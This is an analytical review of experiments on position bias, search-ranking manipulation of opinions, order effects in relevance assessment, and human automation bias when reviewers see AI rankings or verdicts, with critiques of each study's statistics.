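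Google's top result received 70% of first clicks when it was at the top of the page and 10% when it was at the bottom. Google's tenth result received 2% at the bottom and 41% at the top. Fourteen other students ranked a sample of the same results in shuffled order, and their average ranking closely matched Google's. So in the reversed lists, people often clicked first on a result that other students considered one of the worst on the page.

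Keane and colleagues doubt that trust in Google explains this. They suggest that people "satisfice", taking the first result that seems good enough instead of looking for the best one. Almost any page about Java might look good enough to someone who wants to know who invented it. A satisficer would favour the top of any list, even one in random order. Two of the three researchers had found the same bias with plain text lists. Satisficing also fits much of the Cornell data, since a student who finds the first summary acceptable has no reason to compare it with the second.

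Of the two explanations, only trust in the ranker could amount to automation bias. Telling half the participants that the list was in random order would help to separate them, but none of these experiments did that. Both explanations could also apply to the same person, who might accept a thinner summary as "good enough" because Google put it first.

### A replication where relevance mattered more

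*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* (Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, 2018) repeated the Cornell design with 25 students in Germany. It used the same three result orders and ten new tasks, such as finding the homepage of a Hamburg zoo. Students saw a fixed page of results for each task instead of writing their own queries. After each task, the students themselves rated the relevance of every summary from 0 to 100.

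The reversed order again made people work harder. They spent 37.6 seconds on each results page, compared with 16.5 seconds in the normal order, but many found what they were looking for. The result Google ranked first received about 80% of first clicks when it was shown at the top of the page, about 55% when it was shown second and about 50% when it was shown last. In the Dublin experiment, it received only 10% when it was shown last.

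Schultheiß and colleagues then compared how strongly position and relevance predicted behaviour, using the F statistic, which is larger when a factor explains more of the variation. Position was the stronger predictor of how often people looked at a summary, with an F of 7.5 compared with 3.6 for relevance. Relevance was the stronger predictor of clicks, with an F of 33.7 compared with 8.3 for position.

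The data can't establish the ten-year decline in trust in Google that the title suggests, because the two samples came from different countries and each had only a handful of people per condition. Most of the German students were studying library and information science or a related subject, and Schultheiß and colleagues think their courses on web search may have made them more careful. If so, the result is encouraging for trained reviewers, although the experiment had no untrained group for comparison.

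The way the students rated relevance may also have exaggerated its influence. They rated the results after finishing each task, when they already knew which one had led to the answer, so a successful click could have raised the rating. At Cornell the ratings came from people who had not done the searches and may not have known what a particular student found promising.

The type of question probably explains part of the difference from Dublin. Many pages name the inventor of Java, but the zoo has only one homepage, so a person who needs it has to keep looking until they find it. Even so, the German students were less likely to choose the best result when it was lower on the page, and position still had a statistically significant effect on clicks. The three experiments differ in how many people a bad ranking misled, but it changed what people chose in all of them.

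### What people come to believe

Choosing a poor page may do little harm if the reader notices and goes back. A larger worry is that the order of results could change what people conclude from them. Epstein and Robertson tested this in a 2015 paper on what they call the search engine manipulation effect. Epstein reprints the paper in *America's Digital Shield* (2023) as part of his testimony to a US Senate committee.

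In the first experiments, Americans used a mock search engine to read about Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates for prime minister in Australia's 2010 election. It offered 30 real web pages on five screens of six results each. One group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard first and those most favourable to Abbott last. Another group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw a list that favoured neither. Participants could read whatever they liked for up to 15 minutes. Before and after the search, they said whom they would vote for.

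Epstein and Robertson summarise the results with a figure called vote manipulation power, or VMP:

$$\text{VMP} = \frac{x' - x}{x}$$

Here *x* is the number of people in the biased groups who chose the candidate their list favoured before searching, and *x*′ is the number who did so afterwards. In the first experiment, each biased group had 34 people. Before the search, eight people in the Gillard group chose Gillard and 23 in the Abbott group chose Abbott, so *x* was 31. Afterwards the numbers were 22 and 24, so *x*′ was 46, an increase of 15, or 48.4%.

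The net change was 15 people out of 68, or 22%, not 48%. The VMP is higher because it is a percentage of only those who already supported the favoured candidate. When opinion starts out evenly split, those supporters are half the group, so the VMP is twice the net share of people who switched. The gap is wider when the candidate starts with less support. A candidate who goes from five supporters in a hundred to ten has gained 100% by this measure, although the net change is only 5% of people.

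The same calculation can be done for all the main experiments. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) reports three of them, from 2016, which used the same method for opinions about artificial intelligence, fracking and whether people are born gay.

| Experiment | People in biased groups | Chose favoured side before | After | Reported shift | Net change as share of everyone |
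|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego 1 | 68 | 31 | 46 | 48.4% | 22.1% |
| San Diego 2 | 68 | 30 | 49 | 63.3% | 27.9% |
| San Diego 3 | 68 | 30 | 41 | 36.7% | 16.2% |
| US, online | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| India, 2014 election | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 10.6% | 3.6% |
| Artificial intelligence | 246 | 124 | 155 | 25.0% | 12.6% |
| Fracking | 286 | 136 | 178 | 30.9% | 14.7% |
| Sexual orientation | 252 | 135 | 159 | 17.8% | 9.5% |

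The effect remains substantial in most rows. In the large US experiment, 70% of people chose Gillard after seeing the list that favoured her, 54% after the neutral list and 33% after the list that favoured Abbott. With random assignment and a sample of 2,100, including the control group, chance is very unlikely to have produced those gaps.

Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, objects that VMP adds the effects of two opposite manipulations, although a real search engine could favour only one candidate at a time. This is a fair criticism of the claim that VMP is the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed. VMP is still useful in an evenly split two-way race, where it is roughly the change in the winning margin, because each switched vote takes one from one side and adds one to the other. It is much harder to interpret with three candidates, and Zweig constructs an example in which it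 reaches 110%.

The Indian experiment had three candidates and was the most realistic, because the participants were eligible voters in an ongoing election. Zweig calculates that the biased lists moved between 2% and 4% of them, depending on the candidate. The experiment had no control group, so it can't show how voters would have moved after reading a neutral list.

Epstein and Robertson nevertheless write in the 2015 paper's abstract that biased rankings can shift preferences by "20% or more". Zweig traces this figure to a second analysis of the Indian data, which raised the VMP from 10.6% to 19.8% by leaving out 56 people who had abandoned the favoured candidate after searching. Epstein and Robertson argue that a search engine could identify such people and not show them the biased list. But they identified these 56 people only from their responses, and dropping unfavourable responses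 will make almost any effect look bigger. Epstein also quotes a figure of 80%, which comes from moderate Republicans in the US experiment. Testing many subgroups makes it likely that at least one will show an extreme result by chance.

People who noticed the bias were not clearly less affected by it. In the US experiment, vote manipulation power (VMP) was 45.0% among the 120 people who mentioned the bias and 36.3% among everyone else. Epstein and Robertson suggest that noticing the bias may increase its effect, but the group was small and the margins of error overlap. In the experiments by Epstein and Li, which did not disguise the bias, between 29% and 50% of people noticed it, and opinions still shifted.

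### When the page is balanced

These experiments show that rearranging a list can change opinions, but they don't show whether people gave too much weight to rank. A person who reads five articles in favour of Gillard and none in favour of Abbott has a reason to prefer Gillard. The order determined which articles people read, and the content of those articles may have changed their opinions.

Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, tried to separate exposure effects from order effects. In an exposure effect, people adopt the view that most of the documents they read support. In an order effect, they give a document more weight because it ranks higher. To reduce the role of exposure, Draws and colleagues showed each participant a single page of ten results, with five on each side of a question. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting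 the data.

The experiment crossed five topics, such as whether zoos should exist, with three levels of ranking bias. The lowest level mixed results from the two sides, and the highest put all five results for one side first. The 364 participants held mild views on their topic and had to spend at least two minutes on the results page. They gave their opinion on a seven-point scale before and after viewing it.

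Seventy percent of participants changed their opinion by at least one point, but the amount of change did not differ significantly between the three levels of ranking bias. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were 8.56 times as likely if ranking bias had no effect as if it had one. Participants also rated the pages as about equally diverse, whatever the order.

This null result is weaker than it looks, because the main analysis measured the size of each change but not its direction. Suppose an unbiased list moves someone one point towards supporting zoos, and a list biased against zoos moves the same person one point the other way. The order reversed the person's conclusion, yet both changes count as one point. Draws and colleagues had planned to use the signed change, but half the lists favoured each side, so the effects could have cancelled out. Measuring the change towards whichever side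 the list favoured would have avoided both problems.

They do report the average signed changes, where a positive number means more support for the proposition:

| Ranking bias | List favoured support | List favoured opposition | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | +0.13 | +0.11 | 0.02 |
| Moderate | +0.21 | +0.04 | 0.17 |
| Extreme | +0.50 | −0.17 | 0.67 |

The gap grows with the bias, as expected if order matters. The gap at the extreme level was statistically significant in an unplanned test (p = 0.01). The planned analysis could have missed this effect, so the experiment doesn't show that the order of results on a balanced page is harmless.

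The study does offer some evidence about how the order of results affects opinions. At the extreme level, 74% of the results people clicked were supportive when supportive results came first, compared with 32% when they came last. Across all participants, those who clicked a higher proportion of supportive results tended to move further towards support, with a correlation of 0.34. This could partly reflect people choosing articles that matched the view they were already moving towards, although Draws and colleagues found no sign that initial opinions influenced the clicks.

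The closest thing to a direct test of trust involves 77 people who read equal numbers of articles from each side. If people gave higher-ranked articles more weight, these readers should still have moved towards the side that came first, but they didn't. However, the group is too small to rule out a modest effect, and its members were selected by what they clicked, which loses the protection of random assignment.

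### Why the results differ

Differences in how much participants saw of each side explain much of the apparent conflict between these studies. In the Australian election experiments, at least five of the six results on the first screen favoured the same candidate, and the online participants spent about five minutes searching, mostly on the early screens. Draws and colleagues put all ten results on one page, and their participants spread their clicks more evenly than web searchers usually do, so they were more likely to come across results favouring the other side.

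The participants also differed in how much they already knew about the candidates. The online American participants rated their familiarity with the Australian candidates at 1.9 out of 10, so a few articles could supply most of what they knew. Those who reported low familiarity had a VMP of 38.7%, about twice that of the others. Indian voters, who knew their candidates well, had a VMP of 10.6% overall. But the Indian experiment, unlike the US ones, also involved three candidates, a live campaign and a real vote to cast, any of which could have reduced the effect. Within India, voters who were less familiar with the candidates didn't shift significantly more than the rest.

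Higher stakes might make people read further or think harder about what they read. None of these experiments tested that, for example by paying some participants for accuracy. The Indian voters had the most at stake, yet they spent slightly less time searching than the Americans who took part online.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. A forced choice between two options can turn a slight lean into a switched vote. Epstein and Li also used an 11-point scale, on which people moved an average of 0.9 to 1.2 points towards the favoured view, or 9% to 12% of the scale's length. In the extreme lists used by Draws and colleagues, people moved an average of about 0.34 points towards the favoured side on a seven-point scale, or 6% of its length. The first result is about twice the second, a much smaller conflict than "a 31% shift" against "no effect". Epstein and Li list the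 experiment by Draws and colleagues among the full or partial replications of their effect, without mentioning that its main analysis found no difference.

Trust may still play a part by influencing how far down people read. Epstein describes an experiment in which participants first answered simple factual questions with a search engine. The right answer was always at the top for one group and could be almost anywhere else in the list for the other. Both groups then researched political candidates using biased lists. The VMP was 34.6% for the group that had learned to rely on the top result and 17.1% for the group that had learned not to. The second group clicked further down the political lists, so they may have shifted less simply because they read a wider range of pages.

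The comparison is flawed because it included only people who had answered all five training questions correctly, which was much harder when the answer was not at the top of the results. This left 255 of 312 people in the group with the answer at the top and 100 of 239 in the other. Those 100 may have been unusually persistent searchers to begin with.

Epstein's group has more recently tested repeated exposure. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* (2025) reports that opinions shift further when people see similarly biased content several times, and *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025) tests biased content on several platforms. Repetition matters for document review, where people may spend weeks reading documents ordered by the same ranker. But repeating people's exposure to one-sided content can't show whether they give a document extra weight because of its rank. The MPE paper also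 repeats the claim that biased results can shift the preferences of 20% to 80% of undecided voters, which is well above the net changes in the original data.

### From searchers to document reviewers

A web searcher usually needs only one good page and can reasonably stop at the first adequate one, but a reviewer who must find every relevant document cannot stop there. In prioritised review, people also open every document down to the cutoff, which removes most of the differences in attention that drove clicks in the Cornell and Dublin experiments. Those experiments therefore provide little evidence of how a reviewer judges document 300 compared with document 3.

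These experiments are more useful where people choose from a list. A lawyer looking for a few key emails, or a hiring committee deciding which CVs to open, faces much the same task as the students and may well leave a good document unread if it is low in the list. The experiments also suggest that people will not search much harder unless the top results look obviously poor.

The opinion experiments apply most directly to people who read the top of a ranking to learn what a collection contains. For example, a legal team might read the 200 highest-ranked emails to decide whether a client is likely to win. If the ranker scores emails that resemble the complaint higher, the team will mostly read evidence for one side and could reach the wrong view of the case even if it judges every email correctly.

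Professional training and accountability may protect reviewers, as the German replication hints. But reviewers have used search engines for years, and the training experiment suggests that habits from factual searches can carry over to other kinds of questions. A reviewer might trust an untested ranker as much as Google, which has proved reliable on simple queries.

A fully reversed list is also unusually easy to notice. The German students spent more than twice as long on reversed pages, presumably because the first few results looked wrong. A reviewer using a good ranker would get no such warning, because the mistakes would be scattered through a mostly sensible list. Joachims and colleagues came closer to that situation by swapping only two results. The page looked normal, and when participants clicked only one of the two, they usually chose the first, even when the second had the better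 summary.

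## Experiments on assessors who judge every document

In web search experiments, the order of results affects both what people look at and how they judge it. Experiments on relevance assessors can remove the effect on what people look at by having everyone judge every document. Any consistent difference between two orders must then come from how people judge what they read. The same applies to prioritised review above the cutoff, where reviewers also read every document.

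Most of these experiments come from research on evaluating search engines, which uses people's relevance judgements as an answer key. The standard method assumes that people judge each document independently of the others. Saracevic (2007) reviewed three decades of relevance research, listed this among five common assumptions, and concluded that none of them holds.

### Hedging in small sets

In *Order effects*, Eisenberg and Barry (1988) gave graduate students a query and 15 document descriptions, ordered by relevance judgements from an earlier study. Some students read from the most relevant description to the least, and the others read them in reverse. In the first experiment, 42 students rated each description from 1 to 7. Those who started with the most relevant descriptions tended to underrate them, and those who started with the least relevant tended to overrate them.

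Eisenberg and Barry's explanation is that people hedge. Giving the first document a 7 would leave no higher rating for a better one, so students who start with a good document give it a 5 or 6. Students who start with a poor document avoid giving it a 1 so that they can still rate a worse one lower.

A second experiment, with 32 students, used an open-ended scale so that nobody could run out of numbers. Clemmensen and Borlund (2016) report in *Order effect in interactive information retrieval evaluation* that the ratings shifted in the same directions, but not by a statistically significant amount. This fits the hedging explanation, although an experiment with 32 participants could easily miss a moderate effect. If hedging is the main cause, it should matter less when a reviewer only marks documents relevant or not relevant, but it could still affect a lawyer who must separate "key" documents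 from merely relevant ones.

The number of documents also seems to matter. In *Does order of presentation affect users' judgment of documents?*, Parker and Johnson (1990) gave about 40 computer science students shuffled lists of citations for their own class assignments. Order had no effect in lists of fewer than 15 citations. Clemmensen and Borlund report signs that, in longer lists, students were less likely to judge the later citations relevant. Because the lists were shuffled, the later citations were no worse on average, so acceptance can decline toward the end of a list even when no system has ranked it. In a best-first list, the same decline could be mistaken for deference to the ranking.

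Huang and Wang (2004), in *The influence of document presentation order and number of documents judged*, tested whether the effect of presentation order depends on set size. They had 48 students rate 80 documents in random order, then rate sets of 5 to 75 documents in best-first and worst-first order. The order effect was significant with 15 and 30 documents, weaker and not significant with 45 and 60, and absent with 5 and 75.

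Huang and Wang suggest that judging 75 documents exhausted the students, who then answered carelessly. Carelessness would make an order effect harder to detect without improving the judgements. Alternatively, hedging may affect only the first few documents, which count for little in the average of a large set. Neither explanation shows that people who review thousands of documents are immune to order effects.

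Xu and Wang (2008), in *Order effect in relevance judgment*, found that in reasonably long lists the effect of position followed a curve instead of a steady rise or fall. They attribute this to several overlapping causes. As assessors learn about a topic, later documents tell them less, so they rate those documents lower. Assessors may also rate a document lower if it answers a part of the question they aren't yet thinking about, or judge more superficially once they have found most of what they need. Rating a document lower because it adds nothing new would be a mistake in legal review, where an email that repeats known facts can still be responsive.

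Assessors' standards can also drift during a long job. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011) examined assessors' errors in a wide range of existing collections and found a high level of inconsistency that increased with time. A difference between the start and end of a ranked review may therefore reflect drift as well as the ranker's influence.

### How the opening documents set the standard

Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration*, varied only the relevance of the documents people read first. The study had 82 participants and three topics, with 48 documents per topic. The first 20 documents were of high, medium or low relevance, depending on the group, and the remaining 28 were the same for everyone. Participants rated each document on a four-point scale.

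People who started with poor documents gave higher ratings to the later ones. This effect, called threshold priming, also occurs in language models. Scholer and colleagues argue that the first documents set people's idea of what counts as relevant, and that people adjust it as they see a wider range. They recommend showing assessors documents of several relevance levels early. A best-first list instead starts with a long run of strong documents.

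*Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification* (Roegiest and Cormack, 2016) reports the experiment closest to prioritised review. Some assessors judged a set of documents mixed with documents chosen at random or because a classifier could not classify them confidently. Other assessors judged the same set mixed with documents chosen because they were likely to be relevant, which is how continuous active learning usually chooses. The first group marked the shared documents relevant 54% of the time and the second group 42%, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

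In these results, people judged documents more strictly when the surrounding documents were strong candidates. The worked example earlier assumed the opposite, that reviewers become more lenient near the top of a ranking because they expect relevant documents there. The percentages combine relevant and irrelevant documents, so they can't show whether the stricter judgements were more accurate. But a reviewer who behaved like this would reject more borderline documents in the part of the list with the most relevant documents, which could reduce recall even though the ranker had placed those documents correctly.

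### The dispute over best-first and random order

Researchers compare search engines using test collections, which consist of documents, search topics and human relevance judgements. Judging every document in a large collection would take too long, so organisers usually pool the top results from each competing engine and ask assessors to judge those. The two best-known organisers have disagreed for more than 20 years about the order in which assessors should read the pooled documents.

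The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which started in the United States in the early 1990s, traditionally sorted documents by their identification numbers. Its organisers worried that assessors would overrate a document if they knew that many systems had ranked it highly. This is a worry about automation bias, though they didn't use the term. NTCIR, a Japanese counterpart, often puts the most promising documents first. Its organisers believed this would help assessors learn quickly what a relevant document looks like, so they would work faster and agree more often. The organisers said comparative tests and interviews supported the choice but never published the details.

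Early small studies gave conflicting answers on whether assessors agree more when they see documents in best-first order. A pilot by Tadele Damessie and others found more agreement when documents were sorted by identification number. The researchers later realised that these numbers can reveal a document's source, so sorting by them may put related documents together. *Presentation Ordering Effects On Assessor Agreement* (Damessie, Culpepper and colleagues, 2018) compared best-first order with random order instead, and found more agreement with best-first order. The second study covered only eight topics with 30 documents each.

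Agreement is also an ambiguous measure of quality. Assessors might agree more because a good order helped them understand the topic, or because the same ranking biased them all in the same way.

Sakai, Tao and Zeng ran a much larger comparison in *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (2022). They pooled the top 15 results from 37 sets of search results on 160 topics, which gave 32,375 topic-document pairs. Their best-first order ranked documents by how many systems had retrieved them and used the systems' rankings to break ties. They hired 24 computer science students and collected eight labels for each pair, four from students reading in best-first order and four from students reading in random order, for a total of 259,000 labels.

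Each student judged 53 or 54 topics, some in each order, for a total of about 60 hours of paid work. They labeled each page "highly relevant", "relevant" or "nonrelevant", or reported that it had failed to load, and they could change a label later. The students knew that the researchers would check how well they agreed with each other, but not that the experiment compared two orders.

The table gives averages across the four sets of labels for each order. Krippendorff's α measures agreement between assessors, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

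| Measure | Random order | Best-first order |
|---|---|---|
| Time between judgements | 14.6 seconds | 14.6 seconds |
| Time to find the first highly relevant document | 308 seconds | 164 seconds |
| Labels changed per topic | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Agreement (α), all topics together | 0.433 | 0.423 |
| Agreement (α), average topic | 0.293 | 0.279 |

Best-first order didn't speed up judging, and agreement was, if anything, slightly lower. NTCIR's organisers had expected it to improve both. Students found the first highly relevant document sooner, but this is almost bound to happen when the best candidates come first. That result also comes from only 32 topics, and every significant difference involved one unusually slow set of random-order labels. Students changed only about 3% of their labels, so few seem to have gone back to correct early judgements after seeing more of the pool.

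The order did affect which search systems ranked higher. Sakai and colleagues used each set of labels to rank 36 systems, which form 630 pairs. They scored the systems with nDCG, a common quality measure that gives most weight to the top results. The better system in a pair differed between two sets of random-order labels in an average of 34 pairs, between two sets of best-first labels in 26, and between a random-order set and a best-first set in 50. Differences between students can't easily explain the higher number when the orders differed, because the researchers assigned students to orders at random.

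The difference was statistically significant on three of the four quality scores. The tests treated the 28 comparisons as independent, but all of them came from the same eight sets of labels, so the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is.

Sakai and colleagues conclude that best-first order makes assessors favour "popular" documents, those that many systems ranked highly. Assessors labelled more documents relevant near the top of the best-first lists, but this could mean that the order was good, that assessors overrated what they saw first, or both. A more direct test would compare the labels given to documents at the top of the best-first lists with the labels the same documents received in random order. Sakai and colleagues have released the data, so anyone could run this test.

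They also tested how well each set of labels would work for a new search system, by removing the documents that only one team had found and ranking the systems again. On nDCG, about 13 pairs of systems changed places with best-first labels and about 17 with random-order labels, probably because new systems also tend to find popular documents. Best-first order is therefore a modest advantage when building a test collection. It could be a drawback in document review, because a relevant document that only one system finds is the kind that most needs an independent human judgement.

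These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, because a bug had added noise to the labels used in the original. The original reported that best-first labels gave "substantially" more similar system rankings and were "substantially" more robust to new systems. In the corrected version both advantages are only slight, and Sakai and colleagues think the first probably has no practical importance. The corrected results still show no real difference in judging speed or agreement. An earlier pilot study had the same bug, so its results are also unreliable.

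TREC has since tried methods closer to prioritised review. In 2017 one of its projects started with an ordinary pool, then used assessors' judgements to decide which documents to show them next. Its organisers recognised that showing top-ranked documents first might bias judgements, but they didn't test for it. Other researchers argued in 2018 that best-first order should not be a problem in practice. The corrected results support them on speed and agreement, but TREC's original concern about overrating is still unresolved.

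### Biases in crowd judgements

*Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Eickhoff, 2018) tested whether people's judgements change when they see other information alongside a document. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged web pages, news stories and medical articles that TREC's assessors had already labelled. The workers matched the existing labels about 80% of the time when they saw only the topic and document.

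To test anchoring, Eickhoff first showed workers only a document's age, its length and an unexplained random number called the "k-Index". They judged whether the document was relevant and were right 49% of the time, about what guessing would give. They then saw the document itself and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose to 67%, compared with 81% for workers who saw everything at once. We would expect this result if 44% of workers had kept their guess regardless of the document's content and the rest had judged normally. Showing the document first and the extra information second did not reduce accuracy.

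The workers were anchored to their own guess, and they may have wanted to appear consistent. Assessors who see a document's rank have made no such commitment, so the rank could affect them less. But a rank from a good ranker is informative, which gives people more reason to rely on it.

In another experiment, Eickhoff showed workers how many earlier workers had called a document relevant. When he made up the numbers, higher counts made workers more likely to call the document relevant, whether it was or not. Evenly split counts had little effect. Showing the true counts reduced accuracy from 80% to 76%, even though most earlier votes were right, apparently because workers copied early mistakes. This is close to deference to a ranker, although the workers were following people.

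Missing information also made workers stricter. They called 59% of documents relevant when age, length and k-Index were all visible, but only 44% when these fields were marked "unknown". In a separate task, workers ranked three documents, only one of which was relevant. They put a particular irrelevant document first 12% of the time when the other irrelevant document was unrelated to it, and 35% of the time when the other was similar to it but a worse match. A ranker often places similar documents close together, so a document might look better than it is when reviewers compare it side by side with a similar but worse one.

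Eickhoff then tested all four biases on 4,500 topic-document pairs, using the true counts of earlier votes. Three workers judged each pair in each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Topic and document only | 79% |
| Three documents to rank | 71% |
| Some information marked "unknown" | 70% |
| Earlier workers' votes shown | 69% |
| Guess required before seeing the document | 63% |

On one set of medical topics, accuracy fell from 71% to 52% when workers had to guess first. These errors also made rankers trained on the labels perform worse. For news stories, one type of ranker scored 0.32 on nDCG when trained on the ordinary crowd labels and 0.21 when trained on the anchored ones. The second score is below the 0.25 achieved by BM25, a simple word-counting method that needs no training labels.

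Crowd workers earning three cents a label may be more easily influenced than lawyers or medical researchers. Eickhoff saw no reason why laboratory participants would not be influenced too, but did not test any.

### When two biases cancel out

A best-first list can influence judgement through contrast, in which people compare a document with those they have already read, and through deference, in which they judge it partly by its position in the ranking. These effects often push in opposite directions, depending on the part of the list.

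| Part of a best-first list | Effect of contrast | Effect of deference |
|---|---|---|
| The strong documents at the top | Lower ratings | Higher ratings |
| Weaker documents just after them | Lower ratings | Lower ratings |
| The long tail, after many poor documents | Higher ratings | Lower ratings |

Suppose reviewers reading in shuffled order would accept 54% of the documents near the top. If, in ranked order, contrast lowers this by 12 percentage points, the size of the drop in Roegiest and Cormack's experiment, and deference raises it by 10, they will accept 52%. Researchers who compared only the two orders would find a difference of two points and might conclude that order hardly matters. Persuading these reviewers to ignore the ranking would remove the deference, so acceptance would fall to 42% and the difference would grow to 12 points.

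This kind of cancellation could have occurred in the experiment by Sakai and colleagues. The overall proportions of highly relevant, relevant and nonrelevant labels were very similar in the two orders, yet the two sets of labels produced different rankings of the search systems. But the proportions would also be similar if both effects were small, and we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is correct.

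The study was also unlikely to show deference, because nobody told the students that software had chosen the order, though they might have noticed that some lists started with unusually good pages. In the experiments by Eisenberg and Barry, Huang and Wang, and Scholer and colleagues, the order came from earlier human judgements. These studies are therefore better evidence about contrast than about automation bias.

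Researchers could better measure deference, as with web searchers, by telling half the assessors that a ranker had ordered the list and the other half that the order was random. Both groups would read the same documents in the same sequence, so contrast should affect them about equally. In real prioritised review, reviewers usually know that software chose the order, so they may defer more than these experiments could detect.

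## Experiments that show reviewers the machine's verdict

Many review tools rank documents and also show a relevance score, a label such as "likely relevant", or advice to include or exclude each one. These visible verdicts make automation bias easier to study, because advice to exclude a relevant abstract is plainly wrong. Researchers can plant such mistakes and count how many people accept them.

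### Screening abstracts

*Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports preregistered experiments on the screening stage of a systematic review. The 977 participants were Western graduate students, Asian holders of bachelor's degrees, and Western professionals. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see AI recommendations, AI disapprovals, or no AI input while deciding which abstracts to include. Everyone also saw some abstracts with the name of a prestigious journal, some with that of a less prestigious one, and some with no journal name.

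The AI's verdicts strongly and consistently influenced decisions in all three samples. The journal names had much less influence, and mainly led people to include more irrelevant abstracts when a prestigious name appeared beside them.

In this design the verdict depended on the participant's group, whatever the abstract. The recommendation group saw the AI recommend relevant and irrelevant abstracts alike, so its advice could not help them tell the two apart and could only shift their criterion for inclusion. Recommendations should lead people to include more abstracts of both kinds, and disapprovals fewer. Disapprovals are the greater danger in a systematic review, because reviewers may never look again at a wrongly excluded abstract, whereas a wrongly included one means someone spends an hour on the full article.

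The participants could not have known in advance that the advice was uninformative, and someone who assumed that the AI was fairly accurate would have been sensible to shift a little towards its advice. The experiment therefore shows how easily a verdict sways people, but not how much worse a team would do with a decent ranker, whose correct verdicts would also help. The weak effect of journal names doesn't show that people defer to machines in particular, because a journal's prestige is much less relevant than an AI recommendation to whether an abstract should be included. A recommendation from a senior colleague would be a fairer comparison.

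### Choosing job applicants

Hiring managers screen CVs in much the same way. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how racially biased AI recommendations affect their choices. According to the University of Washington, where the study took place, 528 people in the United States chose candidates for 16 occupations, from computer systems analyst to housekeeper. Participants picked three people to interview from each set of five CVs. Four of the CVs came from equally qualified men, two of them white and the other two Asian, Black or Hispanic. The researchers added the fifth, from an unqualified applicant, to disguise the purpose of the experiment.

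Participants judged the first set without advice. The later sets came with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias matched rates that the team had measured in real language models, while under severe bias every recommended candidate was of one race. Without advice, or with neutral advice, people chose white and non-white candidates equally often. With moderately biased advice, they tended to favour whichever group the AI favoured. With severely biased advice, their choices followed the AI's about 90% of the time.

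A participant who rejects the unqualified applicant has three interview places for four good candidates, so one racial group must get two places and the other one. An impartial participant would give each group the extra place half the time, so each candidate would have a 75% chance of an interview. If the 90% refers to the extra place, a candidate from the favoured group had a 95% chance and a candidate from the other group had a 55% chance.

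Because the four candidates were equally good, nothing in the CVs contradicted the advice. The experiment tested whether an AI's advice can decide between equal options, and it did in nearly all cases. People might resist more when the text clearly favours a different answer. But document reviewers also see many borderline cases, and a ranker with a consistent bias could decide most of those without any single decision looking wrong. Participants always completed the set without advice first, so tiredness may have made them more compliant later, but it can't explain why their choices matched the direction of the bias.

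Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, gave participants a mock dashboard that showed an AI's ranking of job applicants. Participants could open each profile at several levels of detail and change the ranking. They looked more at the applicants near the top. Those who spread their attention evenly tended to look at more information overall and made better selections, while those who hardly searched made poor ones.

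Malin and colleagues call this status quo bias, meaning that people treat the AI's order as the default. But position bias alone could produce the same pattern of attention. The link between searching and good selections is also only a correlation, because people chose how much to read, and a conscientious person will probably both read more and judge better.

### Machine or colleague

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece, designed to separate automation bias from ordinary anchoring. Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, already marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 that was attributed to either a colleague or an AI system. The fair grade was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were right, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. Teachers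 then gave their own grade.

When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had proposed it, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. When the proposed grade was too lenient, labeling it as the AI's made no significant difference. For the harsh grades, Goulas and colleagues report that the distance from the fair grade was 22% larger under the AI label, based on a regression estimate of 0.30 points. The plain averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%.

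A teacher who left the grade at 5 would have been off by 3 points. On average, the teachers removed about half of that error whichever label they saw, and the AI label explains only a small part of the error that remained. Much of the rest may come from anchoring on the number 5. The experiment would have needed another group that saw no proposed grade to measure how close to 8 the teachers would have come by themselves.

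Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* states the result too broadly, because it holds only for harsh grades. In both versions, teachers rated the AI less favourably than the colleague. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to teachers' belief in the AI's ability and responsibility, which is hard to reconcile with those lower ratings. The teachers gave the ratings after grading, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

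If the same asymmetry exists in screening, people will accept an AI's mistaken exclusions, which do more harm, more readily than its mistaken inclusions. One grading exercise per teacher is weak evidence for that, but an experiment with real abstracts could easily test it.

### Checking and editing suggested labels

Some workflows have a model label every document and a person check the labels. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of checking in the experiment with 2,784 people that the *International AI Safety Report* cites. Participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted, and said whether the figure was correct. The researchers had supplied these figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistake that language models make on this task. They scored only the last seven tables,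 four of which had a wrong figure.

Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they flagged a suggestion as wrong. The other half only had to flag it. The extra step made people flag fewer suggestions, and they accepted more of both the wrong figures and the correct ones. This group's accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but this difference disappeared once the analysis took account of age, attitudes and other characteristics.

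So the extra effort mainly changed how much evidence people wanted before they disagreed with the AI, and had little effect on how well they could tell when it was wrong. That is still a problem for a team that cares most about catching the AI's errors. Software that asks reviewers to write a reason when they override a relevance label, but not when they accept it, could have the same effect.

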